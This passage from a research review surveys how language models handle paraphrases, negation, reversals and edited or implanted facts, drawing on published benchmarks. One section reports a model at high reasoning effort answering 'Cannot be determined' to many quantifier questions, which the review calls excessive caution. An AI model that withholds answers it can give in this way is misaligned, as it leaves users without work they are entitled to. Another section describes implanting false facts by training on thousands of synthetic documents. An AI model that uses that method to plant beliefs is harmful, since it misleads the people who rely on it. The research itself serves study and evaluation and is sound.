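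Another option is to penalize differences only where the answer should stay the same. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, did this for pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender. They labeled each pair by whether the difference should affect the response, and applied their consistency objectives only where it should not. When training included both kinds of pairs, the model's responses did not get worse on prompts where race or gender mattered. The same approach could work for paraphrases and negations, but it would depend on labeling the pairs correctly.

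## Does a fact taught in many wordings bring its logical consequences with it?

A model trained on many wordings of a fact usually learns only some of the fact's logical consequences. It can normally answer new wordings of the same question, but it often fails when a question asks about the fact in the reverse direction or needs one more step of reasoning. Models learn more of the consequences from varied documents about the fact than from paraphrases of a single text, perhaps because some of those consequences appear in the documents.

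Most studies in this area use paraphrases to teach models new facts. They are only indirect evidence about consistency training, because they don't penalize a model for answering two wordings differently. But they come close to testing the shared-representation hypothesis's prediction that a model which learns to answer "Amsterdam" under every wording should also start to accept that Pauw was born in the Netherlands. Invented facts make this test cleaner, because the model cannot have learned their consequences in earlier training.

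### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, taught GPT-3 facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. For 30 of the people, the name always came before the description, and for another 30 it always came after. The researchers then tested the model with new wordings in both orders. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the largest version of GPT-3.

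| Order in training | Tested in the same order | Tested in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The model had learned the facts well enough to use them under new wordings. The 50 percent score is lower partly because answers had to match exactly, which is harder for descriptions than for names. In the reverse order, the model failed almost completely. When prompted with a description, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

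Larger models and a larger dataset did not help. The training data also included a third group of 30 people whose facts appeared in both orders. These examples could have taught the model that such facts are reversible, but they made no difference.

The reversed sentence follows logically from the original, because if A is B, then B is A. It is also a paraphrase under a broad definition, so the reversal curse is a failure of entailment consistency and, in this broad sense, of paraphrase consistency. Training on thirty wordings in one order made the model robust only to other wordings in that order. ParaRel has a similar limit, since its blank always stands for the object of a fact. However, when the model fails to recall the director's name, it contradicts itself only if it names someone else as the director.

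The order of question and answer also mattered in instructions. Berglund and colleagues trained Llama models on instructions of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]". On questions the models had seen only in such instructions, they gave the required answer more than 80 percent of the time. When the instructions instead read "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]", which asks for the same behavior, they did so less than 7 percent of the time.

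GPT-4 showed a similar gap for real people. It named a celebrity's parent in 79 percent of cases, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity in only 33 percent. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but did not name Tom Cruise as her son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

### Varied biographies make facts retrievable

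Training a model on varied wordings of a fact can strongly affect how it stores that fact. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested the models on the other half.

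With one biography per person, the models could reproduce the text but answered only 9.7 percent of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person that differed in wording and sentence order, they answered 96.6 percent correctly. Accuracy was 41 percent when only the wording changed and 70 percent when the same sentences were repeated in five different orders, so varying the order seems to have mattered at least as much as varying the words.

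Allen-Zhu and Li also trained simple classifiers to read the facts from the models' internal states. With one biography per person, a classifier identified the employer only about 2 percent of the time until just before the text named it. The model had apparently tied the employer to the preceding details instead of to the person. With five varied biographies per person, the classifiers identified all six attributes almost perfectly near the start of the text, before it gave any of them.

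This is good evidence that teaching a fact in varied wordings can produce what the shared-representation hypothesis requires, a single stored fact that the model can use to answer many questions. It is still unclear whether the model can also use it to answer questions about the fact's consequences.

### What the models could not do with the facts

The sequel, *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), tested this on the same kind of data with a task called inverse search, in which a model is given a person's attributes and asked for the name. The models were trained on such questions about half of the people, so they had seen what the task required, but their accuracy on the other half was near zero. It stayed near zero when the question listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name, and also when every sentence of the training biographies began with the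 person's full name. Accuracy improved only when the biographies gave some attributes before the name.

Shuffling the sentences helped so much with ordinary questions because it separated the attributes from each other, but it could not help with inverse search because the name still came first.

Other tests kept the name first but required one more step. For example, if Anya was born in October, she was born in an even-numbered month. Allen-Zhu and Li took models that could recall people's birth dates and majors almost perfectly, trained them to answer questions like those below about some people, and tested them on others. To create a ranking that the models could not already know, they gave each of 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score. The table gives accuracy in percent.

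| Question | Guessing | Direct answer, 10,000 people in training | Direct answer, 50,000 people | Relevant facts written first, 50,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was Anya born in an even month? | 50.0 | 75.9 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Was Anya born in a later month than Sabrina? | 54.2 | 65.4 | 85.6 | 99.0 |
| Is Anya's major luckier than Sabrina's? | 50.5 | 52.5 | 53.9 | 99.6 |

The models needed examples from tens of thousands of people to reliably sort just twelve months into odd and even. When they compared majors, their accuracy stayed close to chance even with 2.5 million examples. But when they first wrote out the months or majors, they were almost always right. They had stored the facts and could learn the rules, but had trouble recalling a fact and applying a rule to it in one step.

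Training models both to write the facts out before answering and to answer directly hardly improved their direct answers when comparing majors. Extra training in recalling the facts also made little difference. A model can therefore be nearly perfect at answering reworded questions about a fact and still be unable to say directly what follows from it.

### Editing a fact with paraphrase and entailment terms

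Researchers can also change a fact that a model has already stored. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, trained a second network to make such edits. It receives a statement and the desired answer, and computes a change to the model's weights. Its training objective, in simplified form, is

L = λ₁L_main + λ₂L_para + λ₃L_ent + λ₄K_near + λ₅K_other.

Suppose the edit should make the model accept that a viper is a vertebrate. L_main is high if the edited model still rejects this statement. L_para is high if it rejects paraphrases such as "Vipers are vertebrates", and L_ent is high if it gets consequences such as "A viper has a brain" wrong. The two K terms penalize changes to the model's other answers. K_near covers related but logically independent claims, such as whether a viper is venomous, and K_other covers unrelated ones, such as whether Chile is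 a country. The λs weight the terms.

L_para compares each answer with the desired one, unlike the consistency losses described earlier, so it is closer to paraphrase augmentation. The objective is useful here because it has separate terms for paraphrases and consequences, so researchers can add either one and measure its effect.

After an edit, the models gave the same new answer to 94.7 percent of paraphrases on zsRE, a set of questions such as "Player Ali Kanaan plays for what team?" On LeapOfThought, a set of true-or-false claims, they judged 75.5 percent of entailed claims correctly.

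The difference between these two figures does not measure the gap between paraphrases and consequences, because the datasets and models differ. On zsRE, the model has to produce a name, so a random guess would almost never be right. On LeapOfThought, a random guess would be right about half the time. The model already judged 58.3 percent of the entailed claims correctly before the edits, which added about 17 points.

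These figures also don't measure the effect of the paraphrase or entailment term, because Hase and colleagues chose the best combination of terms for each dataset, and the best one for both of these datasets left out both terms. Ordinary retraining on the new answer did about as well, with 94.4 percent on paraphrases and 72.5 percent on entailed claims. On zsRE, training on a single wording was apparently enough for the model to give the new answer to other wordings.

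The effect of each term comes from a separate comparison, which used one run per condition. This table gives the percentage of successful updates.

| Dataset | Term added | Tested on | Without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | paraphrase | paraphrases | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Wikidata5m | paraphrase | paraphrases | 64.1 | 81.1 |
| LeapOfThought | entailment | entailed claims | 76.4 | 71.9 |

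The paraphrase term made no difference on zsRE, where there was little room for improvement, but it helped considerably on Wikidata5m, a set of facts about people. However, the share of predictions on other facts that stayed the same there fell from 71.0 to 63.0 percent, so the edits changed more claims that they should not have affected.

The entailment term did not help, and the apparent decline on LeapOfThought was not statistically significant. This was not a strong test, because the term originally applied to fewer than 10 percent of the training examples. An entailed claim is informative only when the edit turns a rejected statement into an accepted one, and the model already accepted most of the statements. Hase and colleagues repeated the usable examples more often to compensate.

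The study could not test whether adding the paraphrase term improves the answers to entailed claims, because no dataset it used has both paraphrases and entailed claims. LeapOfThought lacks paraphrases, and zsRE and Wikidata5m lack entailed claims.

Another result suggests that good scores on entailed claims can overstate how logical a model is. Before any edits, when the LeapOfThought model got a main statement right, it also judged the entailed claim correctly 85.6 percent of the time. When it got the entailed claim wrong, it should logically have rejected the main statement, but it did so only 16.5 percent of the time. The model tended to call main statements true regardless of its answers about their consequences, so it may have judged the two separately.

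### Ripple effects

Edits can also fail by leaving related facts out of date. A model edited to say that the footballer Lionel Messi has moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami should also change its answers about his league and country of residence. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests this with RippleEdits, a benchmark of several thousand edits. The paper counts only edits that worked for the edited fact, and only test questions about facts that the model could state correctly before the edit.

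One test of model editing is close to paraphrase. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should give the same answer when a question calls him Prince Roger Nelson. Accuracy on such aliases was at least 86.8 percent for every model and editing method tested. Another test covers logical consequences, such as the fact that Prince must also be the new sibling's sibling. Accuracy on this test varied widely. ROME, a method that changes the weights thought to hold a particular fact, scored 53.8 percent on randomly chosen facts in the model GPT-J but only 5.5 percent on facts about popular subjects.

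The methods that change weights scored between 38 and 66 percent on average across the six types of test. These methods do not train on many wordings of each fact, so the results are little evidence about paraphrase training itself. But they are further evidence that a model can recall a new fact when its subject is called by another name and still fail to update the facts that depend on it.

The researchers suggest that popular subjects are harder because more facts depend on each edit. A model's training data probably contains many separate statements about where Messi lives, for example, and changing his team leaves the associations learned from them in place. But the edited model repeated the old answer in only 20 to 27 percent of the ROME failures they examined, depending on the model. In the rest, it gave a different wrong answer, produced unrelated text or output a statement that the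 answer was unknown.

Telling the model to imagine that the new fact was true worked better than changing its weights. For a Llama model, this raised the average score by 29 points over ROME. With the same method, GPT-3 still answered only 31 to 69 percent of the logical questions correctly. In a sample of its responses to those questions, it declined to answer 49 percent of the time.

### Learning a fact from the prompt and from training

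Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared prompting and training more carefully in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the same documents in its prompt.

The model answered reverse questions about the invented celebrities from the reversal-curse study almost perfectly when the facts were in its prompt. When it had been trained on the facts instead, its accuracy was near zero. That score probably exaggerates the failure, because the test was multiple choice with four names, so guessing would score 25 percent. The trained model scored lower because it always chose names it had been trained to produce, and the correct names were not among them.

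Prompting also worked better than training alone for syllogisms about nonsense words, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." Training alone still produced some correct conclusions. The researchers suggest the model may reach some of these by association, since sentences linking X to Y and Y to Z make it more likely to link X to Z, even without logic.

Their richest dataset describes 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real names. Training on it produced some correct reversals without special help. With real names, for example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" may not be able to reverse it directly. But if the model has also learned that eagles have wings, it can use that fact to connect eagles to birds. Other facts about the same things can therefore support a consequence that rewording a single fact would not.

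Lampinen and colleagues then had a model read the training documents and write down what followed from them, and added the results to the training data. This largely closed the gap, and in many cases the trained model did better than the one with the documents in its prompt. But this doesn't show that paraphrases alone would be enough, because a model had already worked out the consequences before training began. Even the simpler version, which worked on one sentence at a time, mixed rewordings with reversals, such as turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". A version that drew inferences across documents generally did slightly better.

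All these experiments used two sizes of one model family. In a 2026 paper, Pres and colleagues still list incomplete logical generalization among the failures of the largest models, but they cite these two studies of reversals instead of reporting new tests.

### Facts implanted through documents

Some researchers now teach models false facts by training them on thousands of invented documents that treat the facts as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than the ones Hase, Cohen and their colleagues edited. For each fact, they wrote a description of a world in which it was true, including background, supporting arguments and possible implications. Another model then turned the description into 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.

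One of the 24 false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tested its consequences in three ways:

- They gave the model a practical task, such as writing code for a smart oven.
- They asked about a direct effect without mentioning the fact, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs.
- They asked for a rough estimate that depended on the fact, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner.

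In all three tests, the trained models usually answered in line with the implanted fact, except when it was blatantly false. Some effects reached distantly related questions. For example, a model trained to believe a false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. A method that edited the weights one short claim at a time did much worse.

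Slocum and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of the same description, and found that the variety of the documents was a key reason the facts generalized so well. This is the most direct evidence that varied documents teach a fact's consequences better than paraphrases do, though it doesn't establish why.

The documents could work better because they state more of the consequences. A textbook chapter and a news article about hot ovens are likely to mention different effects, including some that the original description left out. A model trained on them could repeat a consequence without inferring it. The estimates several steps away from the fact are harder to explain this way, because the documents are less likely to mention them.

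Varied documents also present the parts of the fact in more orders. Some might mention the cake before the oven temperature, while others mention the temperature first. This would help with reversals in the same way as biographies that put the name last. The documents can also link the fact to many related ones, which would give the model the indirect routes that Lampinen and colleagues describe. To separate these explanations, researchers could remove every statement of the tested consequences from both the documents and the paraphrases, and balance the order in which the parts of the fact appear in each.

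Models can apply even successfully implanted facts inconsistently. One model used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems but called the law false when asked to find errors in a text. Implanted facts were less stable when they contradicted basic knowledge of the world, probably because the model still had many true facts that conflicted with them.

Models given false facts in their prompts drew the consequences about as readily as models trained on those facts, but often abandoned the facts when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to combine the two approaches by training a model on documents that each matched a fact stated in its prompt. This model held to such facts better than an ordinary prompted model, but still abandoned them after repeated objections. Models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact held to it more firmly.

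### Missing logic or one-way storage?

Most of the evidence suggests that the reversal curse occurs because models store facts in one direction only, though it looks like a failure of logic. GPT-4 and Gemini can both reverse "A is B" when the sentence is in the prompt, whereas a model that could not reverse it at all should fail even then.

Berglund and colleagues suggest an explanation. When a model trains on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", it learns to predict the film from the name. This training can add information about the film to the model's representation of Barrington, but it doesn't reward adding information about Barrington to the representation of the film. More wordings that put the name before the film would still train the model only to predict the film from the name.

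If so, changing the direction of training should help even without teaching any logic. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in its normal order and again with the words reversed but names kept intact. The sentence about Barrington would become "A Journey Through Time of director the is Daphne Barrington". The reversed text contains no new facts or explanations of rules, but the models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same computing power.

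The type of training matters too. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model that learns by filling in missing passages, reached about 80 percent accuracy on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. Changing the fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points.

However, one-way storage cannot explain every failure in this section. The questions about even months and lucky majors started from the person's name, as in training, and the models still struggled to answer them directly. The table lists the likely causes.

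| Failure | Example | What helps | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a fact | naming the director of a film after learning only what the director made | stating the fact in the prompt, or training in both directions | the model stored the fact in one direction |
| Using a fact in a further step | saying whether Anya was born in an even month | writing out the month first | the model has trouble recalling a fact and applying a rule to it in one step |
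| Updating related facts | changing Messi's country along with his team | stating the new fact in the prompt, though only partly | the model stored the related facts separately |

Some failures may still come from weak reasoning. On the hardest questions in the dataset of nonsense categories, the training documents gave only one fact about a category, and the model had to infer everything else from its parent category. Putting those documents in the prompt barely helped on these questions. Long prompts full of nonsense words can also cause errors, however, so the test doesn't measure logic alone.

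Paraphrase training should help more with some of these causes than with others. It can make a fact easier to recall from new wordings. This should help a model that reasons in writing before it answers, because it can state the fact and then work out what follows. It should help less when the model has to answer immediately.

To retrieve a fact through written reasoning, a model also needs steps that lead to it. In 2023, GPT-4 could give the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9 percent of the time but the previous sentence only 0.8 percent. Yet Allen-Zhu and Li found that it could identify the Bible verse before a given one by recalling the verse's number, subtracting one, and recalling the verse with that number. This method doesn't work for the novel because its sentences aren't numbered. Paraphrases that always present a fact in the same order would not give the model such steps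 either.

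## Do the two kinds of consistency go together in current models?

A model's consistency across paraphrases is a poor predictor of its logical consistency. Some models barely react to ordinary rewording but often fail on stacked negations or on a claim's exact opposite. Larger models and models that reason before answering usually do better on both kinds of consistency. On short, simple questions, they are almost as consistent logically as they are across paraphrases, but they still fail on harder questions, and reasoning sometimes causes new errors.

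### What a correlation could show

If the models that are steadiest under rewording were also the most logically consistent, this wouldn't show that one property produces the other, because accuracy alone can raise both. Suppose a model judges statements true or false, gets each one right with probability a, and makes its errors at random. Its answers to a statement and a paraphrase agree if it gets both right or both wrong. Its answers to a statement and its negation differ, as they should, in exactly the same cases. Both consistency scores therefore equal

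a² + (1 − a)²,

which is 0.58 for a model with 70 percent accuracy and 0.82 for one with 90 percent. Across a group of such models, the two kinds of consistency would correlate perfectly, even though none of the models has any ability to match its answers to each other.

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.88 between models' accuracy on syllogisms and how consistently they answer versions of the same syllogism with different content. The more accurate models also tended to rank higher in LMArena, which ranks models by users' preferences, so general ability probably explains much of the correlation.

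Comparing models of similar accuracy would partly solve this problem. Researchers could also check whether the facts a single model states consistently across paraphrases are the ones it handles correctly under negation. That would remove differences in size and training, though the model may do better on both tests for the facts it knows best. Neither comparison would show how paraphrase training affects a model.

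Even the link between consistency and accuracy depends on the questions. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, the more accurate forecasters were also more consistent on questions from prediction markets, under both paraphrase (a correlation of 0.57) and negation (0.60). On questions written from news articles, the correlation was only 0.13 for paraphrase and −0.36 for negation, so the more accurate forecasters were, if anything, less consistent under negation.

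### Comparing the errors within a model

Another approach is to compare the sizes of the two errors in the same model, but this requires a common scale. Fluri and colleagues scored paraphrase violations by the largest gap between any two wordings of a question. That gap tends to grow with the number of wordings, while their negation score always compares two answers.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* avoids this problem by measuring every violation by the profit a trader could guarantee from it. A model fails a check if its violation is at least as large as giving a claim a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed 56 percent of the paraphrase checks and 58 percent of the negation checks on the market questions. It failed only 27 percent of the entailment checks, but these are easier to pass because p(A) ≤ p(B) allows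 a range of answers, while the other two rules require an exact match.

Imel and Qi found a much larger difference between the two errors in three small open models: Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. They built 24 miniature worlds, each with exactly two possible outcomes. In one world, a sealed box contains a token that is either red or blue. As in their simulations, the model updates its earlier probability for a claim after receiving four peers' probabilities. Half of the requests also include an audit record with the true color.

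Let q(red) and q(blue) be the model's probabilities for the two claims, and q(red′) and q(blue′) its probabilities for their paraphrases. The complement error for one wording is

A = |q(red) + q(blue) − 1|,

and the paraphrase error is

H = ½(|q(red) − q(red′)| + |q(blue) − q(blue′)|).

Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.75 to the two wordings of "red", and 0.4 and 0.35 to the two wordings of "blue". The complement error is 0.2 for the first wording and 0.1 for the second, or 0.15 on average. The paraphrase error is 0.05, a third as large. In the experiment, the complement error was two to ten times the paraphrase error, depending on the model and on whether it saw the audit record.

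The ratio only roughly measures how much harder logic is than rewording. A model that overstates every probability by 0.1 has a paraphrase error of zero but a complement error of 0.2, so a general bias toward high numbers affects only the complement error. The complement request also replaces every probability in the prompt, while the paraphrase changes only the claim.

Models' trouble with the word "not" cannot explain the gap, because the main test describes both outcomes without using that word. When Imel and Qi replaced claims like "the token is blue" with explicit negations like "the token is not red", the complement error rose for Qwen and Llama but fell for Gemma.

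The errors were also uneven. When Qwen saw the audit record, its two answers added up to exactly 1 for 215 of the 288 pairs. The other quarter were off by about 0.67 on average, which accounts for the overall average error of 0.17. Random variation explains little of this, since Qwen's answers didn't change when the researchers repeated some of these requests 80 times.

All three models are very small by current standards. The results may not hold for frontier models, given how well GPT-5 did on complements in the study by Imannezhad and colleagues.

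### ChatGPT and the older models

In an earlier study from 2023, Jang and Lukasiewicz found a different split when they compared ChatGPT and GPT-4 with two older models, ELECTRA-large and T5-large, on four of the BECEL datasets. These are the percentages of inconsistent answers, averaged over the datasets used for each test, so lower is better.

| Test | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | ELECTRA-large | T5-large |
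|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 13.8 | 15.2 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Negation | 16.7 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 15.6 |
| Symmetry | 20.8 | 18.5 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Transitivity | 7.2 | 3.0 | 24.5 | 24.1 |

ChatGPT was less consistent than the older models on paraphrases and symmetry but more consistent on transitivity. Jang and Lukasiewicz also describe it as better on negation. On average it did better than ELECTRA, which kept its answer for 77 percent of the negated pairs in one dataset, but T5 did about as well as ChatGPT. Symmetry is a logical property, but its results followed the same pattern as those for paraphrases, perhaps because both require the answer to stay the same.

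The comparison is not entirely fair, because researchers had trained the older models on each task, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 worked from a prompt alone. ChatGPT was also inconsistent on 14 to 21 percent of the paraphrases it had written itself. Either those paraphrases changed the meaning, or ChatGPT failed to recognize that the meaning was the same.

### Rewordings that require logic

Recognizing why some rewordings leave the answer unchanged requires logic. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, built 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four reformulations. One base question states that the ground is wet if it is raining, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. The table shows how four reformulations change this question, and the percentage of cases in which each model answered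 both the base question and the reformulation correctly.

| Reformulation | Example | Answer | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive voice | "Is the ground made wet?" | yes | 99.7 | 94.3 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| Negation | "Is the ground not wet?" | no | 99.1 | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 94.6 |
| Double negation | "Is it not the case that the ground is not wet?" | yes | 98.0 | 96.0 | 93.1 | 93.1 | 84.6 |
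| Contrapositive | the rule becomes "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining" | yes | 98.6 | 95.9 | 92.8 | 93.8 | 72.4 |

The benchmark mixes tests of paraphrase consistency and logical consistency. The passive version is a paraphrase in the narrow sense, while the single negation directly tests negation consistency. Double negation and the contrapositive are paraphrases only in the broad sense that they are logically equivalent to the original.

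GPT-5.4 did equally well on single negation and the passive voice, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on single negation. Most models did worse on double negation and the contrapositive than on single negation, even though only single negation changes the right answer. Extra negations therefore seem to have caused more trouble than the need to change the answer.

How consistent a model was in the passive voice did not predict how well it handled a single negation. o4-mini was the best at both, but GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort was second best in the passive voice (99.0 percent) and the worst at negation (92.3 percent). Across the seven setups that Gu and Chen tested, including two with high reasoning effort, the two scores correlate at about −0.3. All the scores are above 92 percent, so small differences could easily change this correlation.

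Gu and Chen's main score is stricter, counting a family as consistent only if all five answers are correct. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini both answered 98.9 percent of the base questions correctly, but were consistent on only 86.6 and 60.3 percent of families, respectively. Some drop is inevitable with five questions, since a model that was right 97 percent of the time and made its errors at random would score about 86 percent (0.97⁵). But GPT-5.4's errors were far from random, since half of its failures came from the questions with nested negations.

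### The effect of scale

Larger models generally answer more consistently when questions are reworded, but the improvement depends on the questions. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions. They graded each answer as correct, incorrect or, for factual questions only, declined. For up to 23 percent of questions, the most common grade across all wordings differed from the grade for the original wording.

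This instability often didn't show up in overall accuracy, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA was 16.9 percent both when Faghih and colleagues used the grade for each question's original wording and when they used the most common grade across its wordings, but the two grades differed for 23 percent of the questions.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of questions with mixed grades fell from 48 percent for the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) to 16 percent for the largest (32 billion). On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, the share was still 35 percent for the largest Qwen3 model and 30 percent for GPT-4.1. The SimpleQA figures understate how much the answers varied, because two different wrong answers get the same grade.

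Steadiness could also reflect a lack of knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B had mixed grades on only 4 percent of the SimpleQA questions, mainly because it declined to answer about 95 percent of them.

Faghih and colleagues did not test logical consistency, but Yoon and colleagues found that larger models also handle negation better. When a question was negated, Gemma 3 repeated its original answer in 61 percent of cases with 4 billion parameters, 53 percent with 12 billion and 37 percent with 27 billion. But general ability was not enough to ensure consistency. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answered more of the original questions correctly than the largest Gemma model, yet repeated their answers more often when the questions were negated.

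In Gu and Chen's results, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini did equally well on passive-voice rewording, where there was little room for improvement, but the full model was 21 points better on the contrapositive and 4 points better on a single negation. The more capable model therefore had a much smaller gap between surface rewording and logic. In the older BECEL results, however, larger models were not reliably more consistent than smaller ones.

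In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) tested rewording and reasoning together. Their prompts describe a line of people through comparisons such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and ask which of the two people at the ends is in front. The reworded prompts state some comparisons the other way around, as in "Bob is behind Amy". Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B gave the same answer to both versions 57 percent of the time, and Qwen3.5-27B 72 percent. In a separate test, the larger model gave the same answer for 75 percent of rewordings without negation and 60 percent of rewordings with it.

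Jiang and Zhai also trained the 9-billion-parameter model on pairs of reworded prompts that used other relations, such as seniority. The model learned those relations perfectly, but its agreement on "in front of" and "behind" rose by only one point, even with a consistency loss, and its accuracy stayed close to chance. Reinforcement learning that rewarded both correctness and agreement raised agreement to 73 percent, about the same as the larger model without additional training. The two methods used different data and amounts of training, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning is generally better.

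This comes close to testing whether paraphrase training improves transitivity, but a model can answer without linking the comparisons. The person at the front appears in only one comparison, so the model can answer from that one alone.

### What reasoning repairs

Reasoning before answering removes many inconsistencies on simpler items, but failures remain or appear elsewhere. Gu and Chen tested GPT-5.4 with no reasoning and with high reasoning effort. The table gives the percentage of families in which the model answered all five questions correctly.

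| Category | What it tests | No reasoning | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | several negations in one question | 50 | 94 |
| Conditional fallacies | invalid inferences, such as from wet ground to rain | 84 | 98 |
| Propositional logic | rules with "if", "and" and "or" | 86 | 100 |
| Quantifiers | "all" and "some" | 92 | 20 |
| Syllogisms | conclusions from two general statements | 94 | 94 |
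| De Morgan's laws | for example, "not both" means that at least one is false | 100 | 100 |
| Multi-hop inference | chains of several steps | 100 | 100 |

Reasoning nearly eliminated failures on nested negation, though some of the original failures may have come from the ambiguity of negative questions in English. But reasoning made GPT-5.4 far less consistent on quantifiers, so its overall score stayed at 86.6 percent. Without the quantifier questions, the score would have risen from 85.7 to 97.7 percent.

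The new errors came from excessive caution. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, including almost half of the base questions. Gu and Chen counted all of these answers as wrong. Caution about quantifiers can be reasonable, since "all unicorns are white" does not imply in modern logic that a white unicorn exists. But Gu and Chen had checked the intended answers by hand, and without reasoning the model answered "Cannot be determined" only five times.

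Telling GPT-5.4-mini to think step by step raised its overall consistency only from 60.3 to 61.7 percent, while setting its built-in reasoning to high effort raised it to 85.4 percent. Most of the gain from built-in reasoning came from equivalent rewordings such as the contrapositive. The model's score on single negations stayed at about 94 percent.

Frontier models may already be so consistent across ordinary paraphrases that reasoning can improve them little. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten pairs of reworded moral scenarios. Each model gave the same verdict for both wordings in nine or ten of the pairs, with or without reasoning. Ten pairs are too few to detect small differences.

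Jiang and Zhai's ordering task shows that the benefit can depend heavily on difficulty. They tested GPT-5.4 at four levels of effort on lines of 4 to 1,024 people, and separately on lines of 2,048.

| Reasoning effort | Same answer, 4 to 1,024 people | Same answer, 2,048 people | Accuracy on original, 2,048 people | Accuracy on rewording, 2,048 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 60.5 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
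| Low | 96.0 | 82.5 | 64.5 | 53.0 |
| Medium | 98.4 | 68.5 | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| High | 99.4 | 67.0 | 94.0 | 65.0 |

On the shorter lines, high effort made GPT-5.4 almost perfectly consistent. On the longest lines, it raised accuracy from 67 to 94 percent on the original prompts but did not improve accuracy on the reworded ones. Agreement between the two versions was highest at low effort, where the model got both versions wrong for about a third of the prompts.

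These failures may be due to the mixture of "in front of" and "behind" as well as the length of the line. On the shorter lines, the reworded comparisons all came from one end, whereas on the longest lines they were scattered at random.

A model can also run out of tokens (pieces of text) before it finishes reasoning. When Qwen3.5-27B finished reasoning on both versions of a prompt, its answers agreed 99.9 percent of the time. But it often reached its 24,000-token limit before answering, and agreement was only 75.4 percent when Jiang and Zhai counted unfinished answers as disagreements.

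## Can training on logic or word meaning improve both kinds?

Training on word meanings or logical rules can improve both kinds of consistency, but there is little evidence that better logic by itself makes a model more consistent across paraphrases. RoBERTa became somewhat more consistent on both paraphrases and negation after training on dictionary definitions. A Llama model trained on implication answered accurately under four differently worded prompts, but it gave almost every statement and its negation the same answer. It did well on both the differently worded prompts and negation only after training on implication and negation together.

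### Why the reverse direction is informative

Logical training also encourages a model to treat paraphrases alike, because the entailment rule requires equivalent statements to be equally probable, while paraphrase training does not directly teach a model to handle negation or entailment correctly.

The negation rule also requires a model to give paraphrases the same probability. "Pauw was born in Amsterdam" and "Pauw is native to Amsterdam" are both opposites of "Pauw was not born in Amsterdam", so a model that follows the rule and gives the negated sentence a probability of 0.3 must give each of the other two 0.7.

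Training examples for logical consistency usually pair a statement with a broader one, or with a single negation. To become consistent across paraphrases, the model would have to extend the rules to paraphrases it never saw paired in training. If it did, and paraphrase training still left logical consistency unchanged, logical training would be the more general of the two. The cleanest test would be to train a model only on logic and measure how often its answers change under rewording. Nobody appears to have done exactly this, but a few experiments come close.

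### Training on dictionary definitions

Jang and Lukasiewicz suspected that models are inconsistent because they don't capture what words mean. Models learn words from the contexts they appear in, but opposites such as "happy" and "unhappy" often appear in similar contexts. A dictionary definition of "unhappy", such as "not happy; sad", makes the opposition explicit.

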